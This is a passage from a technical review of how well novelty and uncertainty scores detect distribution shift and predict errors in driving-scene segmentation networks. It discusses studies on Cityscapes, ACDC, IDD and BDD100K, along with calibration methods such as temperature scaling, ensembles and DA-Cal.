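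BDD100K allows a looser version of this design, with New York as the reference and the San Francisco Bay Area as the new place. Its videos come from tens of thousands of drivers, so each region has many cameras rather than one shared camera. If the mix of devices is similar in both regions, the camera adds noise to both groups without favouring either. The test would cover a moderate change of place, because both regions are in one country and have the same kinds of signs. The engineer would also have to use BDD100K's labels, some of which are wrong, to match weather and time of day between the regions.

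Neither Schmidt and colleagues nor Keser and colleagues ran either of these comparisons. Their results show that novelty scores detect images from a new dataset taken in a new place, but not how much of that is due to the place.

### Comparing regions without camera images

One way to remove the camera's influence is to compare driving logs instead of images. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with logs from road tests of automated vehicles in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*. The logs record the position, speed, direction and size of surrounding road users, the test vehicle's own motion, and the structure of the road. All the vehicles ran the same version of the driving system, so changes in the system could not be mistaken for changes in the surroundings.

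The method compresses each driving scenario into 64 numbers and trains a classifier to predict which of two sets a scenario came from. If the sets are alike, the classifier is right half the time. If its accuracy is a, then 2 × (a − ½) estimates a lower bound on the total variation distance between the sets, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

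| Sets compared | Classifier accuracy | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Different weeks, same region | 53.3% | 0.067 |
| Different regions, same week | 66.5% | 0.330 |

The difference between regions was about five times that between weeks. Lu and colleagues attribute it to lasting differences in roads, the mix of traffic and the way road users interact. Even so, the classifier assigned one in three scenarios to the wrong region. This separation is much weaker than the near-perfect separation for IDD, but the logs contain no information about buildings, signs or light. The result is evidence that place affects driving, but it provides little information about how new a city looks to a camera.

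Their mathematics also shows why a detectable shift need not affect every measure of performance equally. Let w(z) be the ratio of how common a type of scenario z is in the new set to how common it is in the old one. If the system performs equally well on the same type of scenario in both sets, the average of any measure ℓ in the new set is

μ_new = E_old[w(z) · ℓ].

When the mix of scenarios shifts, the average of a performance measure changes only if the scenarios that become more or less common score unusually high or low on that measure. Suppose U-turns make up 10% of scenarios in one region and 30% in another. Passengers feel discomfort in 20% of U-turns and 5% of other scenarios, while the system misses a vehicle in 2% of both. The rate of discomfort rises from 6.5% in the first region to 9.5% in the second, but the rate of missed vehicles stays at 2%. A classifier that looked only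 for U-turns would tell the regions apart with 60% accuracy, so the shift is detectable even though it raises only the rate of discomfort.

The size of a shift is also a poor predictor of its effect. In an artificial test by Lu and colleagues, a classifier separated two sets with an accuracy of only 53.1%, close to the figure for data from different weeks. Yet the share of events that they counted rose from 34.7% in the old set to 41.0% in the new one. The sets differed in a small part of the data, where their measure happened to count events. A measure that counted only events elsewhere would not have changed.

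Reweighting the old data brought the estimate in that test to 39.2%. On real logs, Lu and colleagues used the same approach to estimate how often passengers would feel discomfort in two later periods, and their estimates were within 1% of the true rates. The correction depends on the system performing equally well on similar scenarios in both sets. In a new city, that assumption fails if the signs look different enough to cause errors in the camera system, because the logs record the traffic but not how the signs look.

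## Uncertainty scores from the perception model itself

An uncertainty score is computed from the perception network's own output, so it is more likely than a novelty score to track that network's errors. However, the network's confidence is often far too high in unfamiliar conditions.

### How the scores are computed

Softmax turns a pixel's raw class numbers, called logits and written z, into probabilities:

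p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k).

The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the maximum softmax probability, 1 − max p_c. It depends only on the winning class. Entropy uses every class:

H = −Σ_c p_c · log p_c.

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches log 19, about 2.94, when all 19 Cityscapes classes are equally likely. Suppose a network gives one pixel 0.6 for road and 0.4 for sidewalk, and gives another 0.6 for road with the remaining 0.4 spread evenly over the other 18 classes. The maximum softmax score is 0.4 for both pixels, but the entropy is 0.67 for the first and 1.83 for the second. The choice may matter little in practice, since de Jorge and colleagues found no significant difference between the two scores on either error prediction or shift detection.

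Both scores take a single network's probabilities at face value. An ensemble instead runs M separately trained networks on the same image and averages their probabilities:

p̄ = (1/M) Σ_m p_m.

The entropy of this average mixes two things, the doubt within each network and the disagreement between them. Subtracting the average of the networks' own entropies leaves the disagreement:

disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m).

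The next table uses invented numbers for two networks and two pixels.

| Pixel | Network A, road / sidewalk | Network B, road / sidewalk | Entropy of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred kerb | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Wet sidewalk | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

At the kerb, the image is ambiguous to both networks, and more training might not help. On the wet sidewalk, each network is fairly confident, but their predictions differ. This disagreement is more likely when the training images contained few wet sidewalks.

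Monte Carlo dropout uses one network to imitate an ensemble. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. If it stays on after training, repeated runs on the same image give different outputs, and the formulas above apply as if each run came from a separate network. This avoids training several networks, but the repeated runs still take time, and a vehicle has to process every frame quickly.

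Evidential uncertainty needs only one run. The network outputs K positive numbers κ_1 to κ_K, one per class, which define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The uncertainty is

u = K / Σ_k κ_k.

In a common convention, each κ is one plus the evidence the network has found for that class. With 19 classes and no evidence, the κ values add up to 19 and u is 1. If the network finds 171 units of evidence for road, the sum is 190 and u falls to 0.1. Splitting the same evidence evenly between road and sidewalk would also give a u of 0.1, but the expected probability of road would be 0.46 instead of 0.91. So u measures the total evidence, while entropy measures how strongly that evidence favors one class.

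### From pixels to one number per image

An alarm for a whole frame needs a single number. The usual method averages the uncertainty U over all pixels of the image:

Ū = (1 / (H · W)) Σ U(h, w),

where H and W are now the height and width of the image in pixels. Large surfaces dominate this average. A pedestrian covering 0.1% of the image can raise it by at most 0.001 if U runs from 0 to 1. A detector can average over its boxes in the same way, but missed objects then don't count.

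Schmidt and colleagues tested the average evidential uncertainty of two segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, the convolutional U3HS and the transformer Prior2Former. Both networks use evidential uncertainty to find unknown objects. The table gives the AUROC for telling each test set from Cityscapes.

| Test set | U3HS | Prior2Former |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.295 | 0.449 |
| IDD | 0.095 | 0.702 |
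| A2D2 | 0.370 | 0.185 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 0.502 | 0.660 |
| Rainy Cityscapes | 0.446 | 0.497 |

Both networks are below chance on ACDC. With U3HS, an ACDC image of adverse weather in Switzerland had a lower average uncertainty than a clear Cityscapes image in about 70% of pairs. U3HS's features did contain the information needed to tell the two datasets apart, because the Gaussian mixture that separated them with an AUROC of 0.9989 used those features.

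Schmidt and colleagues give several reasons. Averaging discards where in the image the uncertain pixels lie. The uncertainty outputs are designed to react to small, compact unknown objects, and neither network was trained on shifted images, which could have taught it to be uncertain about them. These reasons would explain an AUROC near 0.5 but not 0.095, which requires shifted images to score systematically lower than unshifted ones.

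One possible cause is a change in what fills the image. Networks tend to be least certain along the borders between objects and on small, distant things. Fog hides many of these and merges the background into one smooth surface. The next example is invented.

| | Share of pixels, clear | Uncertainty, clear | Share of pixels, fog | Uncertainty, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth surfaces | 80% | 0.05 | 92% | 0.08 |
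| Borders and small objects | 20% | 0.50 | 8% | 0.60 |
| Whole image | 100% | 0.140 | 100% | 0.122 |

Fog makes the network less certain about both kinds of pixel, but average uncertainty falls because fewer pixels are of the uncertain kind. A different camera can have the same effect if it records softer edges. This may partly explain why A2D2, which shows ordinary German streets, has an AUROC below 0.5 for both networks. The other possible mechanism is overconfidence. For example, a network might label a black night sky as building, with little uncertainty, across a third of the image.

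Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because it would raise U3HS's 0.095 on IDD to 0.905 but lower Prior2Former's 0.702 to 0.298. An engineer would need examples of the shift to know whether to reverse the score, and the answer can differ between networks and between shifts.

Uncertainty values for individual pixels can still be useful when their average is not. Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles lying on the road, and measured how well the uncertainty map picked out the obstacles. Between clear images and the thickest fog, Prior2Former's average precision rose from 66.6% to 69.6%, while that of U3HS fell from 55.8% to 50.1%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, U3HS also flagged 40.8% of normal pixels in the thickest fog, up from 26.1% in clear images.

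### Expected calibration error

A network is well calibrated if, among all pixels to which it gives 90% confidence, 90% are correct. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts pixels into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct pixels:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where |B_m| is the number of pixels in bin m and n is the total. The next table shows the calculation for 100 pixels.

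| Bin | Pixels | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 70 | 0.95 | 63 (90%) | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 13 (65%) | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 10 | 0.45 | 5 (50%) | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The ECE is 0.06, or 6%. The network is overconfident in the top two bins and slightly underconfident in the lowest.

ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates correct pixels from wrong ones. If the network gave all 100 of these pixels a confidence of 0.81, its overall accuracy, the ECE would be zero, but the confidence would contain no information about which pixels are wrong. If it instead gave 0.99 to every correct pixel and 0.95 to every wrong one, the ECE would be high, even though every wrong pixel would rank below every correct one.

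Pooling can also hide calibration errors. Suppose that, in one confidence bin, a network is overconfident by 10 points on foggy pixels and underconfident by 10 points on equally many clear ones. The pooled ECE is zero because the errors cancel. Correcting each kind of image separately might leave the network overconfident by 5 points on both. Calibration would then be better in fog and in clear weather, but the pooled ECE would rise to 5%. De Jorge and colleagues use a counterexample of this form to prove that improving the ECE on each part of a dataset does not guarantee an improvement on the whole.

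### Confidence on Indian roads and in Swiss weather

In 2023, de Jorge and colleagues studied how segmentation networks' uncertainty changes under covariate shift. They compared older networks built on ResNets with the newer transformers SETR, Segmenter and SegFormer and the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt. All were trained for segmentation on Cityscapes. They tested the networks on Cityscapes, IDD and ACDC, counting only the 19 Cityscapes classes. To measure calibration, they sampled 20,000 random pixels from each image, after checking that the results were already stable at about 10,000.

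From Cityscapes to ACDC, the relative mIoU error (100 minus mIoU, divided by the same figure for the best network on Cityscapes) rose by a factor of about 2 for the newer networks and 3 for the ResNets. The relative calibration error rose by a factor of about 40 for all the networks. The study concluded that the newer networks were much more robust but not significantly better calibrated.

Comparing 2 with 40 exaggerates the contrast. The best network's mIoU error on Cityscapes was about 19%, so no network's error could be more than about five times that. Calibration errors on Cityscapes were close to zero, so much larger multiples were possible. The factor of 40 is also relative to the best-calibrated network on Cityscapes, not to each network's own calibration error there. The paper gives exact values for a few networks in a side experiment on training settings.

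| Network | mIoU: Cityscapes / IDD / ACDC | ECE: Cityscapes / IDD / ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (BiT version) | 76.4 / 57.5 / 47.5 | 0.67 / 5.18 / 19.47 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.4 / 64.1 / 58.8 | 0.77 / 5.53 / 18.95 |
| Segmenter | 76.2 / 62.0 / 63.2 | 0.83 / 4.14 / 18.59 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 / 62.5 / 59.4 | 1.93 / 6.46 / 21.37 |

Each network's expected calibration error (ECE) rose 11- to 29-fold from Cityscapes to ACDC. It went from under 2% to roughly 20%, whether the network's mIoU on ACDC was 47.5% or 63.2%.

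If the networks were overconfident in every bin, an ECE of 19% also means that they mislabelled at least 19% of the ACDC pixels. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident bin cannot be larger than the share of wrong pixels in that bin.

Segmenter's mIoU was slightly higher on ACDC than on IDD, but its ECE was more than four times as high on ACDC. ECE weights every pixel equally, while mIoU weights every class equally, so confident errors over large surfaces, such as the night sky, could raise ECE a lot and lower mIoU only modestly. ECE on a mixed dataset therefore depends partly on which classes fail.

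### Ranking errors and detecting the shift

De Jorge and colleagues used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well a network's confidence predicts its errors. The newer networks led on ACDC but not on Cityscapes, where the ResNet-based networks' confidence predicted errors better than most newer networks' did. If the ratio pools pixels from all four ACDC conditions, part of the newer networks' lead there may come from giving night images lower confidence than rain images.

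For shift detection, they averaged each network's confidence over the image to separate Cityscapes images from IDD and ACDC images combined. The small ResNet-18 did best on this test, and networks with a higher mIoU tended to do worse. AUROC ranged from roughly 0.4 to 1.0 across the networks, so averaged confidence can fail as badly as averaged evidential uncertainty. When they instead looked for individual pixels of unknown classes in IDD, such as auto-rickshaws, AUROC was between roughly 0.7 and 0.8 for every network.

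De Jorge and colleagues treat the negative relation between mIoU and shift detection as a trade-off between accuracy and uncertainty. But confidence on a shifted image is a fault only where the network is wrong, and the AUROC for shift detection also penalizes a network for staying confident in fog that it labels correctly.

| | Accuracy, clear | Confidence, clear | Accuracy, adverse | Confidence, adverse |
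|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older network | 95% | 96% | 65% | 80% |
| Newer network | 96% | 97% | 80% | 95% |

The older network's confidence falls by 16 points on adverse images, so its average confidence separates them fairly well. The newer network's confidence falls by only 2 points, so it would score lower on AUROC. Yet it makes far fewer mistakes, and both networks are overconfident by 15 points.

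The results partly support this reading. On ACDC, the newer networks were more accurate and ranked their errors better, so some of their confidence was justified. But their calibration error on ACDC was not clearly lower than that of the ResNets, as it should have been if they were confident only because they were right. Some of the lost separation is therefore a real fault, and the AUROC can't show how much.

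More accurate networks do not always rank their errors better either. Among the ResNets, those with a higher mIoU on ACDC had a lower rejection ratio. Mask2Former, which predicts whole object masks with a class for each, had the highest mIoU on all three datasets. It ranked its errors best on Cityscapes but much worse than other networks did on ACDC, even though its calibration error rose less steeply.

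### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a number T before the softmax:

p = softmax(z / T).

A T above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and a T below 1 sharpens them. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 for road, sidewalk and terrain give road a probability of 0.87 at T = 1 and 0.67 at T = 2. Road still has the largest logit, so the predicted label doesn't change. Engineers choose the T that gives the true labels of held-out images the highest probability.

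A temperature that suits one kind of image may not suit another. Most of the networks were already well calibrated on Cityscapes, so a T fitted there is likely to be close to 1 and to change little in snow or darkness. Consistent with this, de Jorge and colleagues found that fitting T on Cityscapes improved calibration overall, but the gains on IDD and ACDC were marginal. It helped SegFormer most, which had the largest calibration error on Cityscapes.

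They also tried a method that sorts the held-out images into 16 groups by their features and fits one temperature per group. A new image takes the temperature of the nearest group. With only Cityscapes images in the groups, night images had no suitable group, and calibration on ACDC barely improved. With images from all three datasets, the method calibrated almost as well as fitting on the test conditions directly. The Cityscapes-only version still improved shift detection, because shifted images tended to land in groups with high temperatures, which lowered their confidence.

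The per-pixel version, local temperature scaling, gives every pixel its own temperature:

p(h, w) = softmax(z(h, w) / T(h, w)).

A small calibration network predicts the map T from the image and the logits. It can change how pixels rank by confidence, whereas a single T leaves the ranking nearly unchanged. For example, if two pixels both have logits of 4, 2 and 0 but one lies in deep shadow, the network could assign that pixel T = 2, lowering its confidence to 0.67 while the other stays at 0.87.

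Local temperature scaling was the best of the three methods on IDD and ACDC, even when its calibration network was trained only on Cityscapes images. For some networks, it beat a single temperature fitted on ACDC itself. It also raised the prediction rejection ratio sharply on ACDC, though not on the other datasets. On Cityscapes, a single temperature worked better.

On Cityscapes, calibration was usually best when the calibration network received only the logits. On ACDC, a version that received only the image did better than one that received only the logits, although the results varied between networks. The logits are unreliable in strongly shifted images, so the appearance of the image may contain better evidence of a likely mistake.

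### Ensembles

Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, trained DeepLabv3+ networks on Cityscapes and tested them on BDD100K. An ensemble usually consists of copies of one network trained from different random starting weights. Networks trained this way, without pretraining, performed poorly here, so the team built five networks with different backbones and different changes to the training images, either random colour changes or the styles of paintings.

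| Cityscapes to BDD100K | mIoU | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 without colour or style changes | 42.8% | 9.55% |
| ResNet-101 with colour changes | 49.1% | 5.07% |
| Average of the five networks | 49.3% | 4.56% |
| Ensemble of three | 55.7% | 1.99% |
| Ensemble of five | 56.2% | 1.09% |

The ensemble of five networks cut the average network's calibration error by about three quarters and beat the best single network's mIoU by 3.6 points. Changing the colours of the training images had already almost halved the calibration error, without adding any computation while driving.

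Averaging helps calibration mainly because it lowers confidence wherever the networks disagree, which corrects overconfidence. If the networks aren't overconfident, averaging can make calibration worse. When Cygert and colleagues trained and tested on images from the video game GTA, the single networks had an average ECE of 0.21%, and the ensemble of five had an ECE of 1.02%.

The ensemble also separated right labels from wrong ones better when the networks moved from GTA to Cityscapes. At a threshold where 95% of the accepted pixels were correct, the largest single network had a recall of 56.5% and the ensemble 71.2%. But an engineer has to train five networks, and the vehicle has to run all of them on every frame.

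BDD100K contains many clear daytime images, so the average shift from Cityscapes is milder than in ACDC. The result is good evidence for using ensembles in a new country with new cameras, but weaker evidence for using them in dense fog or at night.

### Calibration after adapting to ACDC

*DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of several networks adapted from Cityscapes to ACDC with unlabelled adverse images. It gives every class equal weight when computing ECE, so its values cannot be compared with the 19% to 21% above. The table shows results for three adaptation methods, DACS, DAFormer and MIC.

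| ECE on ACDC | DACS | DAFormer | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Cityscapes only | 44.3% | 32.7% | 25.8% |
| Adapted, no repair | 32.5% | 22.8% | 18.9% |
| Single temperature from Cityscapes | 28.1% | 20.2% | 15.7% |
| Per-pixel temperature from Cityscapes | 26.6% | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Ensemble | 25.7% | 17.7% | 14.6% |
| DA-Cal | 18.7% | 12.2% | 10.6% |
| Trained on ACDC labels | 18.4% | 12.6% | 8.8% |

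Adaptation alone lowered the calibration error by about a quarter to a third. The ensemble again beat temperatures fitted on Cityscapes, but it removed only about a fifth of the remaining error, far less than in the 2021 tests on BDD100K. DA-Cal removed 42% to 47% and came close to networks trained on ACDC's labels, though even those were far from perfectly calibrated. In a separate comparison, from GTA to Cityscapes, Monte Carlo dropout lowered DAFormer's calibration error from 12.6% to 10.4%, while the ensemble lowered it to 9.1%.

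DA-Cal trains a small network that predicts a temperature for every pixel. The difficulty is that ACDC's labels are off limits, so nothing measures directly whether a temperature is right. DA-Cal uses the effect on training as a substitute:

1. The small network softens the segmentation network's own predictions on Cityscapes and ACDC images by dividing the logits by its temperatures.
2. A temporary copy of the segmentation network takes one training step with these softened predictions as labels.
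3. DA-Cal tests the copy on images that combine regions from both datasets, with true labels for the Cityscapes regions and the network's most probable classes for the ACDC regions.
4. It adjusts the temperatures in the direction that would have made the copy do better on this test.
5. The real segmentation network then trains on a complementary mixture, using both the softened predictions and the most probable classes.

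Li and colleagues justify this with an equation showing that, if the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, training on them has the same expected effect as training on definite labels. The equation holds for labels drawn at random according to the probabilities, but the method always takes the most probable class. The equation is a good motivation for the method but doesn't prove that better training always means better calibration.

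DA-Cal's experiment from GTA to Cityscapes also shows that calibration can improve while segmentation accuracy falls. Replacing definite labels with uncorrected probabilities improved DAFormer's ECE from 12.6% to 8.6% but lowered its mIoU from 68.3% to 61.3%. Using both kinds of label with DA-Cal's temperatures gave an ECE of 5.8% and an mIoU of 69.4%.

DA-Cal needs unlabelled images of the conditions the vehicle will drive in, so it can't prepare a network for weather that nobody has recorded. A lower ECE across ACDC also doesn't show that averaged confidence would identify the worst frames within one night drive.

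### Uncertainty-aware IoU

ACDC has its own measure of how useful a confidence map is. It uses the dataset's mask of unclear regions, described earlier. For a chosen threshold, the measure treats every pixel with lower confidence as flagged. The score for each class is

UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI),

where TI (true invalid) counts flagged pixels in unclear regions and FI (false invalid) counts flagged pixels in clear ones. TP, FP and FN count only pixels that the network did not flag. Averaging over many thresholds between 0 and 1 gives the average uncertainty-aware IoU (AUIoU). If confidence is 1 everywhere, the network flags nothing and AUIoU equals ordinary IoU.

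Suppose an image has 100 car pixels, 80 clear and 20 unclear. The network labels 75 of the clear pixels, 8 of the unclear ones and no others as car.

| Pixels flagged | TP | TI | FN | FI | UIoU for car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0.83 |
| The 20 unclear pixels | 75 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| The 17 wrong pixels | 83 | 12 | 0 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 20 clear pixels with correct labels | 63 | 0 | 17 | 20 | 0.63 |

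Flagging a mistake in an unclear region raises the score. If the network mislabels a car pixel in a clear region, flagging it doesn't improve the result for the car class, though it removes a false positive from the class the network chose. The score therefore depends more on whether the flags match what humans can see than on whether they predict the network's errors.

Sakaridis and colleagues tested three networks they had trained on ACDC. The next table gives the AUIoU of DeepLabv3+ with three kinds of confidence map. The ideal map has confidence 0 in unclear regions and 1 elsewhere.

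| Confidence map | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| Ideal map | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 |

The softmax map generally scored lower than a constant map, which carries no information. Across all three networks, it beat the constant map only once, by half a point, for DeepLabv2 at night. The ideal map gained the most at night, with 7.9 points for DeepLabv3+ compared with 1.5 in both rain and snow. Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that softmax is a poor measure of confidence.

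The softmax map loses partly because of how the measure treats thresholds. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network gives some clear pixels a confidence of 0.8 and labels 80% of them correctly. Every threshold above 0.8 flags all of these pixels, so the correct ones count as false alarms at a fifth of the thresholds. A map that is always 1 avoids this penalty. A low AUIoU is therefore weak evidence that confidence fails to rank errors. The tests also involve no shift, since the networks had trained on all of these conditions.

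Training a network to recognise the unclear regions did not solve the problem. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a network on the whole ACDC training set, with a separate output for these regions and the masks as labels. With its learned confidence, the network reached an AUIoU of 52.0%, compared with 53.0% when confidence was fixed at 1.

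## Whether novelty scores rise with perception error

A novelty score can warn of mistakes only if it is higher where the network makes more of them. Few studies have measured both a novelty score and error against labels on the same driving images, and most of those compare one whole condition with another or mix several conditions in one test.

### Three thicknesses of fog

Schmidt and colleagues examined fog more closely because their novelty score detected it worst of all the shifts. They suspected that light fog barely changed the pictures, so it was hard to detect but also did little harm. To check, they split Foggy Cityscapes by fog thickness and compared the AUROC of their Gaussian mixture with the mIoU of two networks trained on Cityscapes, Prior2Former and U3HS.

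| Fog (β) | Visibility | AUROC of the novelty score | mIoU, Prior2Former | mIoU, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | about 600 m | 0.678 | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| 0.01 | about 300 m | 0.872 | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| 0.02 | about 150 m | 0.985 | 68.5 | 51.9 |

Thicker fog was easier to detect and reduced both networks' accuracy more. The correlation between AUROC and mIoU was −0.93 for Prior2Former and −0.96 for U3HS. The three levels differ only in fog.

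Each correlation rests on three points, however. With three points, the chance that two unrelated, normally distributed quantities correlate at least as strongly as r is

p = (2/π) · arccos |r|,

which gives 0.24 for Prior2Former and 0.18 for U3HS. A correlation would have to reach about 0.997 to meet the usual 0.05 standard. The order of the levels also guarantees a fairly strong result. If one quantity rises at each step and the other falls, their correlation over three points always lies between −0.5 and −1. Any instrument that responds to fog, such as a visibility meter, would therefore have passed this test.

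The increases in AUROC do not match the losses in mIoU well either. Between the lightest and the middle level, AUROC rose by 0.19 and Prior2Former lost 2.2 points of mIoU. Between the middle and the thickest level, AUROC rose by only 0.11 and Prior2Former lost 5.2 points. This is partly because AUROC cannot exceed 1. The raw novelty scores might follow the error more closely, but the comparison used AUROC.

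The test can only compare conditions, because each number in the table describes a whole set of images. The table does not show whether, at 150 metres of visibility, the images with the highest novelty scores also have the most errors.

Schmidt and colleagues' experiment with foggy Lost and Found images, described earlier, gives a less favourable result. The next table lists the novelty score alongside each network's average precision at finding the obstacles.

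| Fog (β) | AUROC of the novelty score | Average precision, Prior2Former | Average precision, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.6 | 55.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.605 | 67.6 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.703 | 68.2 | 49.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.882 | 69.6 | 50.1 |

Across the three fog levels, the correlation between novelty and Prior2Former's average precision is +0.998. This is stronger than either correlation with mIoU, but precision rose with novelty, whereas a useful warning would need it to fall. U3HS did get worse, but it lost 4.1 points in the lightest fog, which the novelty score detected worst. From the middle to the thickest level, the novelty score's AUROC rose by 0.18 and U3HS's average precision rose by half a point. These results don't contradict the mIoU figures, because finding unknown obstacles is a different task from labelling known classes. They do mean that the same rise in novelty can accompany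 a loss or a gain, depending on the network and the task.

Becker and colleagues provide stronger evidence at this level because their 120 artificial degradations cover many more cases, although they warn against treating their score as a calibrated predictor of failure. Evidence from real night images is more mixed. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) compared artificial night images with real ones in feature space. It concludes that the comparison captured the overall difference between day and night but was less useful for judging how well a detector would perform on BDD100K, perhaps because it missed the fine detail that detection depends on.

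### Filtering Indian images

The best evidence that novelty scores rise with error across images comes from Keser and colleagues. They tested three DeepLabv3+ networks, trained on Cityscapes with different backbones, on IDD. Their novelty score used a normalizing flow on Grounding DINO features, with the Cityscapes training images as the reference set. They ranked the Indian images by this score and measured accuracy on the most familiar 75%, 50% and 25%.

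| IDD images kept | ResNet-50: mIoU / mean accuracy | ResNet-101: mIoU / mean accuracy | MobileNetV3: mIoU / mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 / 62.8 | 45.9 / 65.1 | 34.2 / 52.3 |
| 75% | 44.7 / 63.6 | 46.8 / 65.8 | 35.4 / 53.3 |
| 50% | 46.9 / 64.8 | 48.4 / 66.5 | 36.6 / 54.1 |
| 25% | 49.4 / 65.2 | 50.5 / 66.4 | 38.4 / 54.0 |

The mIoU rose at every step for all three networks, whereas discarding images at random would have left it about the same on average. The novelty score came from a separate model that never used the segmentation networks, so the result is evidence that images one model scores as familiar tend to be easier for another.

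Discarding three quarters of the images raised the ResNet-50 network's mIoU by 5.8 points, a modest gain for the number of images lost. It cut the network's error (100 minus mIoU) by about a tenth. Switching from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 raised mIoU by 2.3 points without discarding any images.

It is hard to judge whether 5.8 points is a good result, because the table has no oracle row showing the mIoU after discarding the images with the most errors. If all Indian images were about equally hard, 5.8 points might be close to the most that even a perfect ranking could gain. If a quarter of the images were easy and the rest very hard, a perfect ranking might gain 20 points. Readers also need the oracle row to compute the prediction rejection ratio.

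Mean accuracy rose much less than mIoU. It is the share of each class's pixels that the network labels correctly, averaged over the classes. Keeping only the most familiar quarter of the images raised it by 2.4 points for ResNet-50, 1.3 for ResNet-101 and 1.8 for MobileNetV3. In the last step, from half the images to a quarter, mIoU rose by 1.8 to 2.5 points, while mean accuracy rose by 0.4 points for ResNet-50 and fell by 0.1 for the other two.

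A change in the mix of classes could produce this pattern. Suppose a network finds 80% of sidewalk pixels and wrongly labels 5% of all other pixels as sidewalk. If sidewalk covers 5% of the pixels, every 100 pixels contain 4 correct sidewalk pixels, 1 miss and 4.75 false positives, so the IoU is 0.41. If sidewalk covers 10%, the counts become 8, 2 and 4.5, and the IoU rises to 0.55, although the network still finds 80% of sidewalk pixels.

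The most familiar Indian images probably show more paved streets with proper sidewalks, because Cityscapes does. Filtering could then raise mIoU even if the network labelled each kind of surface no better than before. Since mean accuracy also rose a little, the mix of classes is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Reweighting the kept images so that each class covers the same share of pixels as in the full set would separate the effect of the class mix from that of better labelling.

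The filter also differs from the alarm that this detector would provide in a vehicle. With the threshold set to accept 95% of Cityscapes validation images, the same encoder and flow flagged practically every IDD image. The alarm would have fired on images in every row of the table, including the quarter on which the ResNet-50 network scored 49.4%. Keser and colleagues instead set their cut-offs by ranking the Indian images against one another. An engineer who had already collected unlabelled images in Bangalore could do the same, for example to choose which to label, but a vehicle arriving there for the first time could not.

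Among images that are all unfamiliar, the score was still somewhat related to error, but it is less clear why. IDD covers two cities, different kinds of road, and varying dust and light, so the ranking could have separated city streets from rural roads, or clear air from smog, without identifying the harder images within any of these groups. Keser and colleagues expect larger gains from a mixture of Indian and German images. They are probably right, but most of the extra gain would come from telling the two countries apart.

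### Day and night in one plot

In an earlier study, *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning* (2020), Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues claim more directly that novelty follows segmentation performance. They trained a small network without labels to tell individual photographs apart, treating each training photograph as its own class. Photographs that look alike end up close together in the network's feature space, and the novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance from the training images in that space.

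They first trained on 11,000 clear daytime images from BDD100K and compared several other sets with them. Night images were the farthest from the training images. Images from KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe, Germany, were closer than BDD100K's own cloudy, rainy, foggy and snowy daytime images. A new camera and country therefore increased the distance less than bad weather did, unlike in the tests that used Cityscapes as the reference set. KITTI was probably closer because BDD100K already contains images from many cameras.

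The test against segmentation error used far fewer images. Only 829 clear daytime images in BDD100K's segmentation subset had labels for segmentation, weather and time of day. Ranjbar and colleagues trained both the novelty network and SegNet, a segmentation network, on 729 of them. They then plotted SegNet's loss, the quantity minimized in training, against similarity to the training images for the remaining 100 daytime images and 115 night images. The night images had higher loss and lower similarity.

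The paper's summary calls this a correlation but gives no coefficient, either for the whole plot or for the night images alone. As in the earlier example of day and night images, pooling alone can produce a correlation. Suppose novelty and loss are unrelated within each group, the groups are equally large, each quantity has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the two group averages lie d apart on both quantities. The pooled correlation is then

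r = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4),

which is 0.5 for d = 2 and 0.69 for d = 3.

Ranjbar and colleagues note that the points are widely scattered and suggest that some scenes, even at night, were better lit than others. If so, and if the score responds to lighting, well-lit night streets should have both lower novelty and lower loss than dark ones. The correlation between novelty and loss among the 115 night images would test this, though with so few images only a fairly strong correlation would be distinguishable from chance.

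### Rejecting pixels with the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance can also score individual pixels within an image. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) used it to decide which pixels of a segmentation map to reject. They computed it from the network's 19 class outputs rather than its features, so it is an uncertainty score even though it uses the Mahalanobis formula.

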